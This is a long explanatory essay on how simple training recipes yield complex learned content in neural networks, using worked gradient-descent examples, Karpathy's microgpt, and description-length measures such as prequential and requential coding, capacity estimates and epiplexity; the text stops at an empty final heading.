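# Learning Rules and Learned Content: Where the Complexity of Trained Neural Systems Comes From

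## The learning rule, the training data and the weights

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a line of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It computes the output by multiplying and adding, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write a short program to find the weights rather than choosing them themselves. This program sets the weights to random values and then adjusts them little by little as it works through examples, a process called training. A trained network may recognise cats or play Go well, even though nobody has written code that describes a cat or a good move in Go.

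Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn to follow the code in an ordinary university course, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they grasped how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, even though every weight can be inspected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, and describe a similar gap between the simple training algorithms that people design and the intricate mechanisms that training produces.

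The answer depends on what "the program" includes, and the literature doesn't define this consistently. Lillicrap and Kording sometimes use "learning rules" for everything on those few pages, and sometimes use "learning rule" for one item in a list that also includes the architecture and the loss. The narrow use is more helpful. A *learning rule* is the formula that determines how each weight changes in response to experience. The *architecture* specifies which units exist and how they connect. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training tries to lower it. These three, along with the starting weights and a handful of settings, make up the *training recipe*, which is everything the designers specify apart from the data, meaning the examples used in training.

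*Learned content* is the features, facts and procedures that training puts into the weights and that the network then uses. It differs from the weights themselves, because an untrained network has all its weights but no learned content.

### One step of gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one weight, and its output is the input times that weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the data is a single example, with an input of 2 and a correct output, or target, of 3. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low, so the squared-error loss is 4.

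Which way should the weight move, and how far? Written as a function of the weight w, the loss is (2w − 3)². Its slope, which in this setting goes by the name of gradient, is 2 × (2w − 3) × 2. At w = 0.5 that comes to −8, so a tiny increase in the weight lowers the loss by about eight times as much. Gradient descent is the learning rule that moves each weight against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

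With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The output rises to 2.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 0.16. Another step takes the weight to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, where the loss is zero.

The number 1.5 comes from the example, since 3 divided by 2 is 1.5, and does not appear in the formula. With a target of 8, the same formula would have moved the weight towards 4. The result also depends on the step size and the architecture. A step size of 0.3 moves the weight from 0.5 to 2.9 and raises the loss to 7.84, and every later step overshoots by more. The model has only one weight, so if a second example with input 4 and target 5 is added, it cannot fit both examples, however long the training runs.

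A real network has too many weights for anyone to work out the gradients by hand, and most weights affect the loss only through a long chain of later operations. Backpropagation finds all the gradients with one run forward and one pass backward. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the network, calculating how much each number along the way contributed to that error. Nudging each weight in turn and measuring how the loss changes would require an extra run for every weight.

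Two weights in a row are enough to show the trick. With an input of 2, a first weight of 0.5 and a second weight of 1, the intermediate value and the output are both 1. The target is 3, so the loss is again 4.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4.
2. The second weight multiplies the intermediate value, which is 1, so the second weight's gradient is −4 × 1 = −4.
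3. The intermediate value reaches the output through the second weight, which is also 1, so the gradient at the intermediate value is −4 × 1 = −4.
4. The first weight multiplies the input, which is 2, so the first weight's gradient is −4 × 2 = −8.

The calculations for both weights use the −4 from the output, which the algorithm calculates once. In a network with a hundred layers, the algorithm works backward in the same way, one layer at a time, and where one value feeds several later ones, it adds up their contributions. Gradient descent then changes all the weights together.

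*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that computing a full set of gradients with the backward method typically takes two to three times as many operations as running the function forward, and always less than six times, however many inputs there are. In the paper's timing test on a function of 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the function itself, while nudging the variables took nearly 29 times as long. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this result by its usual name, the cheap gradient principle. The backward method does need more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward run. Without the saving in computation, a simple rule such as gradient descent would be impractical for a network with billions of weights.

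### A complete example: microgpt

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a single Python file of about 200 lines that trains a tiny language model of the same family as ChatGPT and then generates text with it. The file uses no outside machine-learning library, so readers can see every step that such a library would normally hide, including backpropagation, which takes about forty lines.

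The data are 32,033 first names. The task is to predict the next character of a name from the characters before it. The 27 possible characters are the letters a to z and a marker for the start and end of each name. For "emma", the network makes five predictions, one for each letter and one for the end marker.

The network is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. It turns each character and its position in the name into a list of 16 numbers. An attention step mixes in information from earlier characters, a small block of further multiplications processes the result, and the network outputs a probability for each of the 27 characters. In Karpathy's code, these parts have 4,192 weights in total.

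The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct next character, averaged over the name. A network that assigns equal probability to all 27 characters has a loss of about 3.3, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

The learning rule is Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that takes about ten lines of code. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first average by the square root of the second. This gives each weight its own step size. On the first step, the division cancels the size of the gradient. Under microgpt's settings, the weight of 0.5 from the example above would move to 0.51 whether its gradient was −8, as in the example, or −800.

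Training runs for 1,000 steps with one name per step, so a run uses only about 3 percent of the list. In Karpathy's run, which took about a minute on a laptop, the loss fell from about 3.3, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 27 characters, to about 2.37, roughly that of an even choice among eleven. The final loss can vary: *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, by Kartones, reports 2.65 for a reworked version with the same number of weights and steps. The program prints the loss for a single name at each step, so the figure varies with the name. After training, the program freezes the weights and generates names one character at a time. The output includes "kamon", "vialan" and "keylen", which sound like names, and "anna" and "lara", which are real names.

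The parts sort as follows.

| Part of microgpt | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Adam's update formula, fed with gradients from backpropagation | Recipe: learning rule |
| One-layer transformer with four attention heads | Recipe: architecture |
| Average negative logarithm of the probability of the next character | Recipe: loss |
| Small random starting weights, a step size that shrinks from 0.01 towards zero, 1,000 steps | Recipe: starting weights and settings |
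| 32,033 names | Data |
| Whatever the 4,192 weights hold about names after the last step | Learned content |

As examples of what the weights hold about names, Karpathy mentions that names often start with a consonant, that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that three consonants in a row are rare. Karpathy did not look for these regularities in the weights, and the network does not store them as explicit rules, but it clearly learned something about names that is not in the code. When the program stays nearly the same, the output depends on the data. Karpathy notes that replacing the first names with a file of city names or short poems would give a network that generates those, with no other change to the program. Readers who commented under the code report having built versions that write emoji stories and melodies.

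### What large systems add

Karpathy argues that microgpt, though far smaller than a system like ChatGPT, has the same core algorithm, and the differences between the two are mostly consistent with this. Large systems train on trillions of tokens, which are chunks of text such as short words or parts of words. Their vocabulary is about 100,000 tokens, where microgpt's is 27 characters, and they have hundreds of billions of weights in a hundred or more layers. Their training runs for months on thousands of specialised chips, which do the same arithmetic in parallel and process millions of tokens per step.

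The code does get longer. Karpathy's earlier project nanochat, which Willison (2025) describes in *nanochat* as a full ChatGPT-style system with its own web interface, has around 8,000 lines and can train a basic conversational model for about $100. It is some forty times as long as microgpt, while the largest language models have tens of millions of times as many weights as microgpt. The comparison is rough, since nanochat is far smaller than those models and lines are a cruder unit than bits, but nothing suggests that the code grows nearly as fast as the number of weights.

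A short recipe can still be hard to find, however. In large training runs, the step size and its schedule, the number of examples in each batch and several other settings all need careful tuning, and the right values depend on one another. Companies run many smaller experiments to predict these values, because a mistake in a full training run can waste millions of dollars. A setting such as 0.01 takes up only four characters in the file but may be the result of a great deal of trial and error. The designers specify the recipe, but they learned much of it from earlier networks.

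### Where the line blurs

The recipe can also supply facts about the world, as image recognition shows. Many image networks use convolution, an architecture in which a small grid of weights slides across the whole picture and detects the same pattern everywhere. If a layer takes in a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels and produces a map of the same size, connecting every pixel to every point of the map by its own weight requires 1,048,576 weights. A convolution with a 3-by-3 grid requires nine. So few weights are enough because an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, and because neighbouring pixels are related. Designers who use convolution build both facts into the architecture, while a fully connected network would have to learn them from examples.

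Microgpt also has a little knowledge of its data built in. The network can process at most 16 characters at a time because, according to a comment in the code, the longest name in the list has 15. Convolution and the 16-character limit are still part of the recipe, because people specified them. But a recipe can contain knowledge of the world, and a few well-chosen lines may replace what a network would otherwise need a million weights to learn.

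Language models also blur the distinction between learning rule and learned content, because part of what they learn seems to be a way of learning. When a prompt contains a dozen product reviews, each tagged "blue" if favourable and "green" if not, followed by an untagged review, a large model will usually supply the right tag. The model did not learn this code in training. Its weights stay frozen as it reads the prompt, and only its temporary activations change. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights evidently hold a general procedure for picking up patterns from a prompt.

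Vladymyrov (*in context paradox*) likens next-word prediction to an evolutionary pressure that favours mechanisms for adapting to the text at hand, because text is too varied to predict from memorised patterns alone. Buckman (*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*) compares starting a session with a trained model to a birth. On that view, training corresponds to evolution, and the real learning happens in the prompt. Buckman also notes two problems with the comparison: language models have more weights than human DNA has room for, and at "birth" they are far more capable than a baby. Buckman guesses that the essential network inside is much smaller than the number of weights implies.

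The analogy is suggestive, but the definitions do not need it. Training put the procedure into the weights, so it counts as learned content, however much it resembles a learning rule. What has to go is the assumption that learned content is a heap of facts. (Learning rules that a computer search has discovered raise the opposite puzzle, since they sit in the recipe although no person devised them.)

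Data that people made for training is the hardest case for the view that a network's complexity comes from "the world". After its first round of training, on internet text, a language model continues documents rather than answering questions. To turn it into an assistant, engineers replace the documents with curated conversations and continue training. The learning rule, the architecture and the loss stay the same. As Karpathy puts it, "Algorithmically, nothing changes". But people wrote or selected those conversations to shape how the assistant behaves, what tone it takes and when it declines to help. The conversations are training data, but they are also deliberate design, and a count of the lines of code omits that work.

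Assistants then usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a person, an ordinary program or another trained network. If it is another network, the few lines of the recipe that call it bring in all of its weights, and with them everything it learned from its own data.

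## Measuring the complexity of a learning rule and of what it learns

Microgpt has about 200 lines of code and 4,192 weights. The ratio of these numbers means little, because a line of code and a weight are different things, and a programmer can change the number of lines just by reformatting the file. The claim that the learning rule is simple and the learned content complex requires a unit that can measure both. The natural candidate is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. An object's *description length* is the number of bits needed to specify it under a stated coding scheme, and programs and weights both have one.

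The trouble is the coding scheme. Once somebody has chosen one, counting bits is easy, but a wasteful scheme makes almost anything look complicated.

### Lines of code and numbers of weights

Lines of code are an unreliable measure even of programs. One reader of Karpathy's microgpt file replied with a small GPT-style program of 117 lines. A single line can also bring in a large amount of code from elsewhere, as when microgpt imports Python's random-number generator. Counting characters at least removes the effect of formatting. The microgpt file is roughly nine kilobytes of text, or 72,000 bits, including comments.

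The number of weights is misleading in a different way. Before training, microgpt has 4,192 weights, but they contain almost no information. They are random draws, and the code sets the random number generator's seed, which determines every draw, to 42. A few lines of the program can therefore reproduce all the starting weights exactly.

A network with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two gigabytes. If it was trained on only three sentences, anyone who has the recipe, the seed and those sentences can rebuild it, so training cannot have added more than the few hundred bytes that the sentences take up. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to argue against methods that compress the weights directly. Such a network's weights are typically neither mostly zero nor arranged in a simple pattern, so a compressor that works only from their final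 values misses the short description. Rounding the weights saves space, but even the crudest rounding leaves one bit per weight, or 125 megabytes here.

The number of bits per weight is also partly arbitrary. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that a weight with unlimited precision could store an infinite amount of information. In practice, networks can work with very little precision. Researchers have trained language models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. A weight with three possible values holds about 1.6 bits, so a billion of them take up about 200 megabytes, compared with four gigabytes in the common 32-bit format.

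### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, with no limit on running time. This measure correctly gives the three-sentence network a low complexity, because the recipe and the three sentences together form a short program that outputs the weights. It also puts programs and weights on the same scale.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* that Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated exactly in general, so researchers use the best compression scheme they have. This gives only an upper bound, because a shorter program might exist. The result also depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount that is the same for every object. That amount hardly matters for gigabytes of weights, but it does for microgpt, a nine-kilobyte file that is far shorter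 than the Python interpreter that runs it.

Kolmogorov complexity counts noise, so it would measure the wrong thing even if we could calculate it exactly. If someone sets a network's weights by tossing coins, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of tosses can output those weights. Their complexity is therefore close to the maximum, although the network can do nothing useful.

The unlimited running time causes the opposite problem. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a short seed into a long string which no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since the program and the seed output it, but nobody with a realistic computer can predict it. Something similar holds for trained networks. Running the recipe on the data outputs the weights, so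 their Kolmogorov complexity can never be much greater than that of the recipe and the data together. If a short program also generated the data, the total is small however much the network learned to do. (Finzi and colleagues respond with a measure called epiplexity, which limits the observer's computing time.)

### Two-part description length

The principle of *minimum description length*, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives up the search over all programs and separates structure from noise. Imagine sending a data set D to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model H and then whatever the model fails to predict:

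L(D) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(D | H) ]

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and P(D | H) is the probability that the model assigns to the data D. A good code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p, so an event with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability one eighth takes three. Describing a repeated pattern once in the model takes fewer bits than encoding each repetition, while noise has to go in the second part of the code, which uses −log₂ P(D | H) bits to encode the data given the model. The size of the learned content is L(H).

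In microgpt, for example, guessing evenly among 27 characters takes 4.75 bits per character. The final loss of 2.37, measured in natural logarithms, equals 3.42 bits, so the trained network saves about 1.33 bits per character. Sending its 4,192 weights at 32 bits each takes 134,144 bits. The savings therefore make up for the size of the weights only after about 100,000 characters, or some 14,000 names if each name takes seven predictions. If the network worked just as well with 8 bits per weight, about 3,600 names would be enough.

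So L(H) depends heavily on how the sender writes down the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a two-part code for a neural network requires choosing a precision, which affects the balance between the parts. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) tried several codes on image-classification networks. Two-part codes and practical network compression failed to compress the data with networks that predicted well. Prequential coding did about ten times better than the alternatives, and Blier and Ollivier concluded that a large number of weights is no obstacle to compression.

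### Prequential coding

*Prequential coding* describes the training that produces the weights rather than the weights themselves. In this setup, a sender has data that a receiver wants.

1. Both start with the same recipe, including identical starting weights.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's predictions, at −log₂ p bits for each character or token.
3. The receiver has the same network and can decode the batch.
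4. Both train their copies on that batch and end up with the same new weights.
5. The sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and the cycle continues.

At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a weight. If Pₜ is the network at step t and Xₜ is the batch that it meets at that step, the total cost is

L = Σₜ −log₂ Pₜ(Xₜ)

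Each term is the loss on a new batch, measured in bits, so the sum is the area under the training loss curve. For the billion-weight network with three sentences, this sum is at most about the length of the three sentences.

This code's weakness is that its length includes all the noise in the data. Suppose a coin lands heads three times out of four, and a network still gives heads a probability of one half. Encoding each toss then takes one bit. Even a perfect predictor would need 0.81 bits per toss, because the coin is unpredictable, so only 0.19 bits come from the network's error. Once the network has learned the right odds, each toss still takes 0.81 bits, though the network learns nothing more from it. A million more tosses would add about 810,000 bits to the description of a model that consists of a single number.

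Qiu and colleagues write this as a general formula. The average prequential code length is the *entropy* of the data, the bits that no predictor could avoid, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the network's predictions. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed when predicting with the wrong distribution. For ordinary text and images, entropy makes up most of the code length. When Qiu and colleagues applied prequential coding to networks with 100 million weights, the code was longer than a plain list of the weights at 32 bits each.

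A common correction is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the finished network. The difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this area as the description length of the final model.

Microgpt suits this estimate because it trains on each name only once and computes the loss on that name first. If the loss fell in a straight line from 3.3 to 2.37 over the 1,000 steps, it would exceed the final loss by an average of about 0.67 bits per character. Over some 7,000 characters, that adds up to about 4,700 bits, or 0.6 kilobytes. The true total is probably smaller, since loss curves usually fall steeply at first and then level off. Even 4,700 bits is a small fraction of the 134,144 bits in the raw weights.

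The subtraction is a heuristic, and Finzi and colleagues explain why it is not rigorous. Both quantities are upper bounds on the true description lengths, so their difference need not be an upper bound on anything. The argument also shows at most that a program of the estimated length exists, not that it would finish in a reasonable time. Yang and colleagues have since proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected difference does bound a description length of the weights. In their experiments on two standard image collections, the difference also tracked the gap between performance on training and test data, with correlations above 0.9.

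### Requential coding

Prequential coding produces a long code because it reproduces the exact training data. Microgpt would have learned much the same things from a different thousand names, so most of the bits that identify those particular names are irrelevant to what it learned. *Requential coding*, which Qiu and colleagues describe in detail, omits these irrelevant bits.

The method uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The code describes the student. The teacher usually has the same architecture, trains on real data and stays a little ahead of the student.

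1. The sender and the receiver agree on the student's starting weights, the learning rule, the settings and a random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches by sampling from its own predictions. With the same seed, the receiver can generate the same series.
3. The sender compares the two networks' probabilities and accepts one candidate, under a rule that makes accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution.
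4. The sender records only the number of the accepted candidate.
5. The student trains on that batch. The receiver regenerates the batch from its number and trains an identical copy.
6. The teacher trains on more real data, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the student predicts heads half the time and the teacher three quarters of the time. In the simplest version of the rule, the sender accepts every candidate that comes up heads and one in three that come up tails, and the accepted tosses are then heads three quarters of the time. With many tosses in each batch, an efficient version needs about 0.19 bits per toss, which is exactly the disagreement between the two networks. When the student has caught up with the teacher, the sender can accept the first candidate every time, and the cost falls to almost nothing. If Qₜ is the teacher at step t, the length of the whole code is approximately

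L ≈ Σₜ KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ)

Each batch also adds a small overhead, which is negligible because the batches in these experiments have more than 100,000 tokens. The receiver does not need the teacher, so the teacher's size adds nothing to the code.

In practice nobody would send a network this way, because the number of candidates the sender has to search doubles with every bit of disagreement. A batch with 100 bits of disagreement would require about 10³⁰ candidates. But researchers who only want the length can skip the search. They train the student directly on samples from the teacher and add up the disagreement, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary training run.

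Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 100 million weights, trained on web text or small images. Per token, the requential code was ten to a hundred times shorter than the prequential one, and the total came to less than four bits per weight. They also tested *compute-optimal* language models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the balance of size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. For these, the total was about 1 bit per weight. Except among the smallest models, the number of bits per weight fell steadily as the models grew, so the total rose more slowly than the number of weights.

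Qiu and colleagues also measured how many bits larger models needed to reach the final loss of their smallest model. More surprisingly, the larger models needed fewer bits, although they had up to about a hundred times as many weights. Larger networks learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer corrections from the teacher. The comparison slightly favors them, because decoding a large network takes more computation, and Qiu and colleagues think some of that computation could shorten the codes of small networks too.

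They also trained on five billion tokens each of several kinds of data. Random strings and simple repeating strings produced very short codes, images much longer ones, and text the longest. Counting the weights would not have distinguished these cases.

The figure of 1 bit per weight is an upper bound, and a better choice of teacher might lower it. The code never gets shorter during training, even if the network forgets something it learned early on, so it may include bits that the finished network no longer holds. The code describes the student exactly, but it only approximates the teacher, a different network with similar behaviour that trained on real data in the ordinary way. Applying the method to a finished set of weights requires running the training again. The largest model in the experiments had a billion weights, so figures for much larger models are extrapolations.

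Both methods also assume that the receiver already has the recipe, so they measure only what training adds. An image network with convolution has some facts about pictures built into its architecture, and the code length does not include those facts. A better recipe can therefore make the learned content shorter.

### How much a network can store

Several researchers have instead measured a network's *capacity*, the most information its weights can hold after training. Morris and colleagues used random data, in which no part helps predict another. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If the trained network's predictions make it possible to encode a sequence in only 4 bits, the network must hold the other 700.

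Morris and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly large collections of these sequences. The models memorised small collections completely, but on large ones the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

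The figure is lower for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented large numbers of people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying a date takes about 16 bits, and specifying all six attributes takes about 47. The city of work adds no bits because the employer determines it. Models stored about 2 bits of such facts per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

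The two experiments test different tasks. Morris and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the exact strings it trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that appeared in the training data in many different wordings, and showed that the model could then use them to answer questions. Neither figure holds for every model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the random-data method to small transformers for arithmetic and found only 0.785 bits per weight.

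Capacity is an upper limit on learned content, and a network can be well below it. Random strings show the difference most clearly. Morris and colleagues filled their models by training them on the same random sequences repeatedly, hundreds of times even for a collection of four million. But when Qiu and colleagues trained a model on random strings in a single pass, it learned almost nothing.

Song and Ye's arithmetic task shows that a network can also succeed with less content than its data seem to require. They trained transformers on half of all division problems in modular arithmetic, which works like a clock face, with a prime number of hours in this case. For a clock of 113 hours, memorising the training answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits. The smallest networks that solved both the training problems and the unseen ones had slightly too little capacity for this, so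 they must have learned something more compact than a list of answers. Somewhat larger networks could have stored the whole list, but they still solved unseen problems as soon as they had learned the training set.

Isolated facts do not allow this kind of saving. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 100 openly available models of different ages about obscure facts, such as the year in which a particular institution opened. Among models of the same size, accuracy showed no statistically significant improvement over time, although reasoning ability had improved quickly. Specifying an exact opening year takes about 9 bits, even when the rough era is known. A network that contains mostly such facts should therefore be much nearer its capacity than one that contains mostly procedures.

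### The recipe and the content in kilobytes

These measurements allow an arithmetic comparison of recipe and content. The lower figure for the billion-weight model's recipe is the length of microgpt. The upper figure is an estimate for nanochat, whose 8,000 lines take up about 360 kilobytes if their average length is the same as microgpt's.

| | Microgpt | Language model with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
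| Recipe, as program text | 9 kB | 9 to 360 kB |
| Weights at 32 bits each | 17 kB | 4 GB |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | 1.9 kB | 450 MB |
| Learned content at 1 bit per weight | 0.5 kB | 125 MB |

The usual contrast between a short program and a complicated network does not hold for microgpt. Even at 32 bits per weight, the network is only about twice as long as the program. Python stores each weight at 64 bits, which doubles the network's size without adding any information about names. At a more realistic 1 bit per weight, the program is about seventeen times as long as what the network learned. The 1-bit rate comes from far larger models with more data per weight, so it may be too high for microgpt, but the estimate from the loss curve gives a similar size of 0.6 kilobytes. A file compressor would shorten the program too, though probably not to half a kilobyte.

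At a billion weights, by contrast, the learned content takes up 125 megabytes, about 14,000 times the length of microgpt's file and about 350 times the length of nanochat's code. Most of the difference comes from scale, since a programmer can enlarge microgpt by changing a few numbers in its file, such as the number of layers, and training it on more data.

### How long an industrial recipe really is

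The recipe for a commercial system may be far larger than 9 or even 360 kilobytes, because companies use large amounts of production software, tune many settings, select their data carefully and train their models in several stages. But this would undermine the comparison only if the recipe came close to the size of the learned content, which is 125 megabytes for a billion-weight model and more for larger models. A recipe of 125 megabytes would be about 2.8 million lines of code like microgpt's.

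Software could reach that length, especially with operating systems and chip designs included. But much of it only makes training faster. For example, *EEmicroGPT* adapts microgpt's algorithm to a processor's caches and vector units, but a slower program would eventually produce much the same network. Other parts, such as the programming language and the code for the architecture, are as necessary for running a trained network as for training it. If they count as part of the recipe, they should also count as part of the trained network's description, so they cancel out when the two are compared.

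Settings take few bits to describe, however much work it took to find them. If a company tries a million versions of its recipe and keeps the best, 20 yes-or-no choices are enough to identify that version, so the search adds at most 20 bits to the recipe's description.

Data selection is a more serious problem for the simple picture. Separate, unpredictable decisions to keep or drop each of a billion documents could carry up to a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, as much as the learned content itself. If a simple filter makes the decisions, describing them takes only as many bits as describing the filter. If the filter is a trained network, its own learned content also counts, which comes to 12.5 megabytes for 100 million weights at 1 bit each.

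Even a short addition at this point can have a large effect. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture with seven times as much useless text as useful text. Each useful fact appeared 100 times, and the models' capacity for these facts fell by a factor of 20. When every useful passage began with the same special token, capacity fell by only a factor of two. Adding the token takes a few characters of code, plus whatever is needed to identify the useful passages.

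Later training stages can bring in other networks, such as a scoring network in reinforcement learning or a stronger model in distillation, where the new model trains on the stronger model's output. Qiu and colleagues describe distillation as increasingly central to training large language models. If the stronger model counts as part of the recipe, the recipe may be longer than the content of the resulting model. But the stronger model's weights are themselves learned content from an earlier training run, so including them adds that run's data without making the learning rule any longer. Requential coding also shows that the new model need not contain everything in the stronger one, because the code records only the choices that the teacher makes.

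Training data that people write or judge themselves, such as the example conversations that turn a language model into an assistant, cannot be reduced to an earlier training run in this way. A large collection of conversations could easily exceed 125 megabytes as plain text, but that figure would include every accident of wording, and the model already predicts ordinary language well before this stage begins. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential coding for this kind of later training, where the number of weights is a poor guide to what a model has learned. The area between the loss curve and the final loss would then roughly measure, in bits, how much the model learned from the conversations.

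## How a simple rule can produce complex content

At a billion weights, a network's learned content can be hundreds of times as long as the code that trained it. Kolmogorov complexity (K) limits where the extra bits can come from:

K(weights) ≤ K(recipe) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

A few added lines can combine the shortest programs for the recipe, the data and the random seed into one program that outputs the weights. The constant c accounts for the length of those lines and depends only on the programming language.

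For microgpt, the right-hand side is about 13 kilobytes. The file, which includes the seed, takes up about 9 kilobytes, and the thousand names that the network trains on take up 4. On a computer that already has Python, this is enough to rebuild weights that Python stores in 34 kilobytes.

### What has to come from the data

Networks that learn from text or images are usually trained on far more data than this, and most of their learned content can come from that data.

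1. The recipe, the data and the seed determine the weights. Microgpt produces the same weights every time it runs. In a large training run, parallel chips may add up numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly. A record of that order would then count as part of the seed, though it would contain nothing useful.
2. The recipe and the seed are short. Code like nanochat's takes up about 360 kilobytes, and any trained network that a recipe calls on got its content from an earlier training run.
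3. The learned content is far longer than the recipe. The estimate of 1 bit per weight is only an upper bound, so it cannot establish this. Isolated facts, such as the opening year of an obscure institution, are better evidence, because they have no much shorter description. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a billion weights can hold 250 megabytes of such facts, about 700 times the length of nanochat's code.
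4. Nearly all of those facts must therefore come from the data.

The conclusion is weaker for grammar, arithmetic or ways of reasoning. The bound is consistent with the data supplying them, but a network might also be able to derive them from very little. For example, Song and Ye's division problems all follow from a single line of arithmetic.

A more radical objection concerns the data themselves. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises the possibility that, with vastly more computing power, simple programs could model text and images by simulating the laws of physics. K(data) would then be small too, and the bound would imply that every network contains very little information. This objection remains hypothetical for text, because no computer that anyone could build would finish the simulation, but DeepMind has run the short program that generates AlphaZero's training data.

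### The puzzle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, learned chess without using any human games. It starts with the rules and a network with random weights, then repeats a cycle.

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations. It usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
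3. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Gradient descent trains the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games.

The search uses computing time to find better moves, and training stores some of the improvement in the weights. The next search starts from a stronger network, so it finds even better moves.

The program generates the training games, so the bound counts only the rules of chess, the training code and the seed. As Finzi and colleagues note, the rules fit into a few hundred bytes and a short program can implement the training algorithm, while the network has tens of millions of weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up at least 40 megabytes. If the training code is about as long as microgpt's, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most around ten kilobytes. By this measure the weights contain very little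 information, although AlphaZero plays chess better than any human.

An even shorter program plays perfectly. It follows every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game and assumes that both sides always choose the best move, a method called minimax. It needs no learned content, but there are so many sequences that no computer could finish the calculation, even for the first move. AlphaZero's weights make up for the missing computing time by letting it choose a good move quickly. Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time, so by this measure the perfect player is about as simple as AlphaZero, even though only AlphaZero can be run in practice.

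### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues respond by limiting the time that a description may take to run. Their definition keeps the two parts of minimum description length, the model and the data that the model fails to predict, but admits only programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program P must be able to calculate the probability of any given outcome, and to generate samples, in at most T steps. For random data X, the best program is

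P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability that it assigns to the data, and E is the average over possible data sets. Its two parts have separate names:

- *Epiplexity*, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that an observer with time T can extract from the data.
- *Time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ], is what still looks random to that observer.

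A series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy, but its epiplexity is close to zero because a tiny program can assign equal probability to every series. The string 010101… has almost none of either. For an observer who has neither the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator nor enough time to search for it, nearly all of the generator's output counts as time-bounded entropy, and the output's epiplexity is also close to zero.

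Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the observers are neural networks. The researchers train transformers of many sizes, measure their learned content by requential or prequential coding, and choose the shortest total description for each amount of computation. The results are estimates because better programs may exist. Prequential coding typically gives values several times higher than requential coding, although the two usually rank data sets in a similar order. Estimating epiplexity is also slow, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a low-compute signal that could guide training from batch to batch.

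### Three rules of eight bits each

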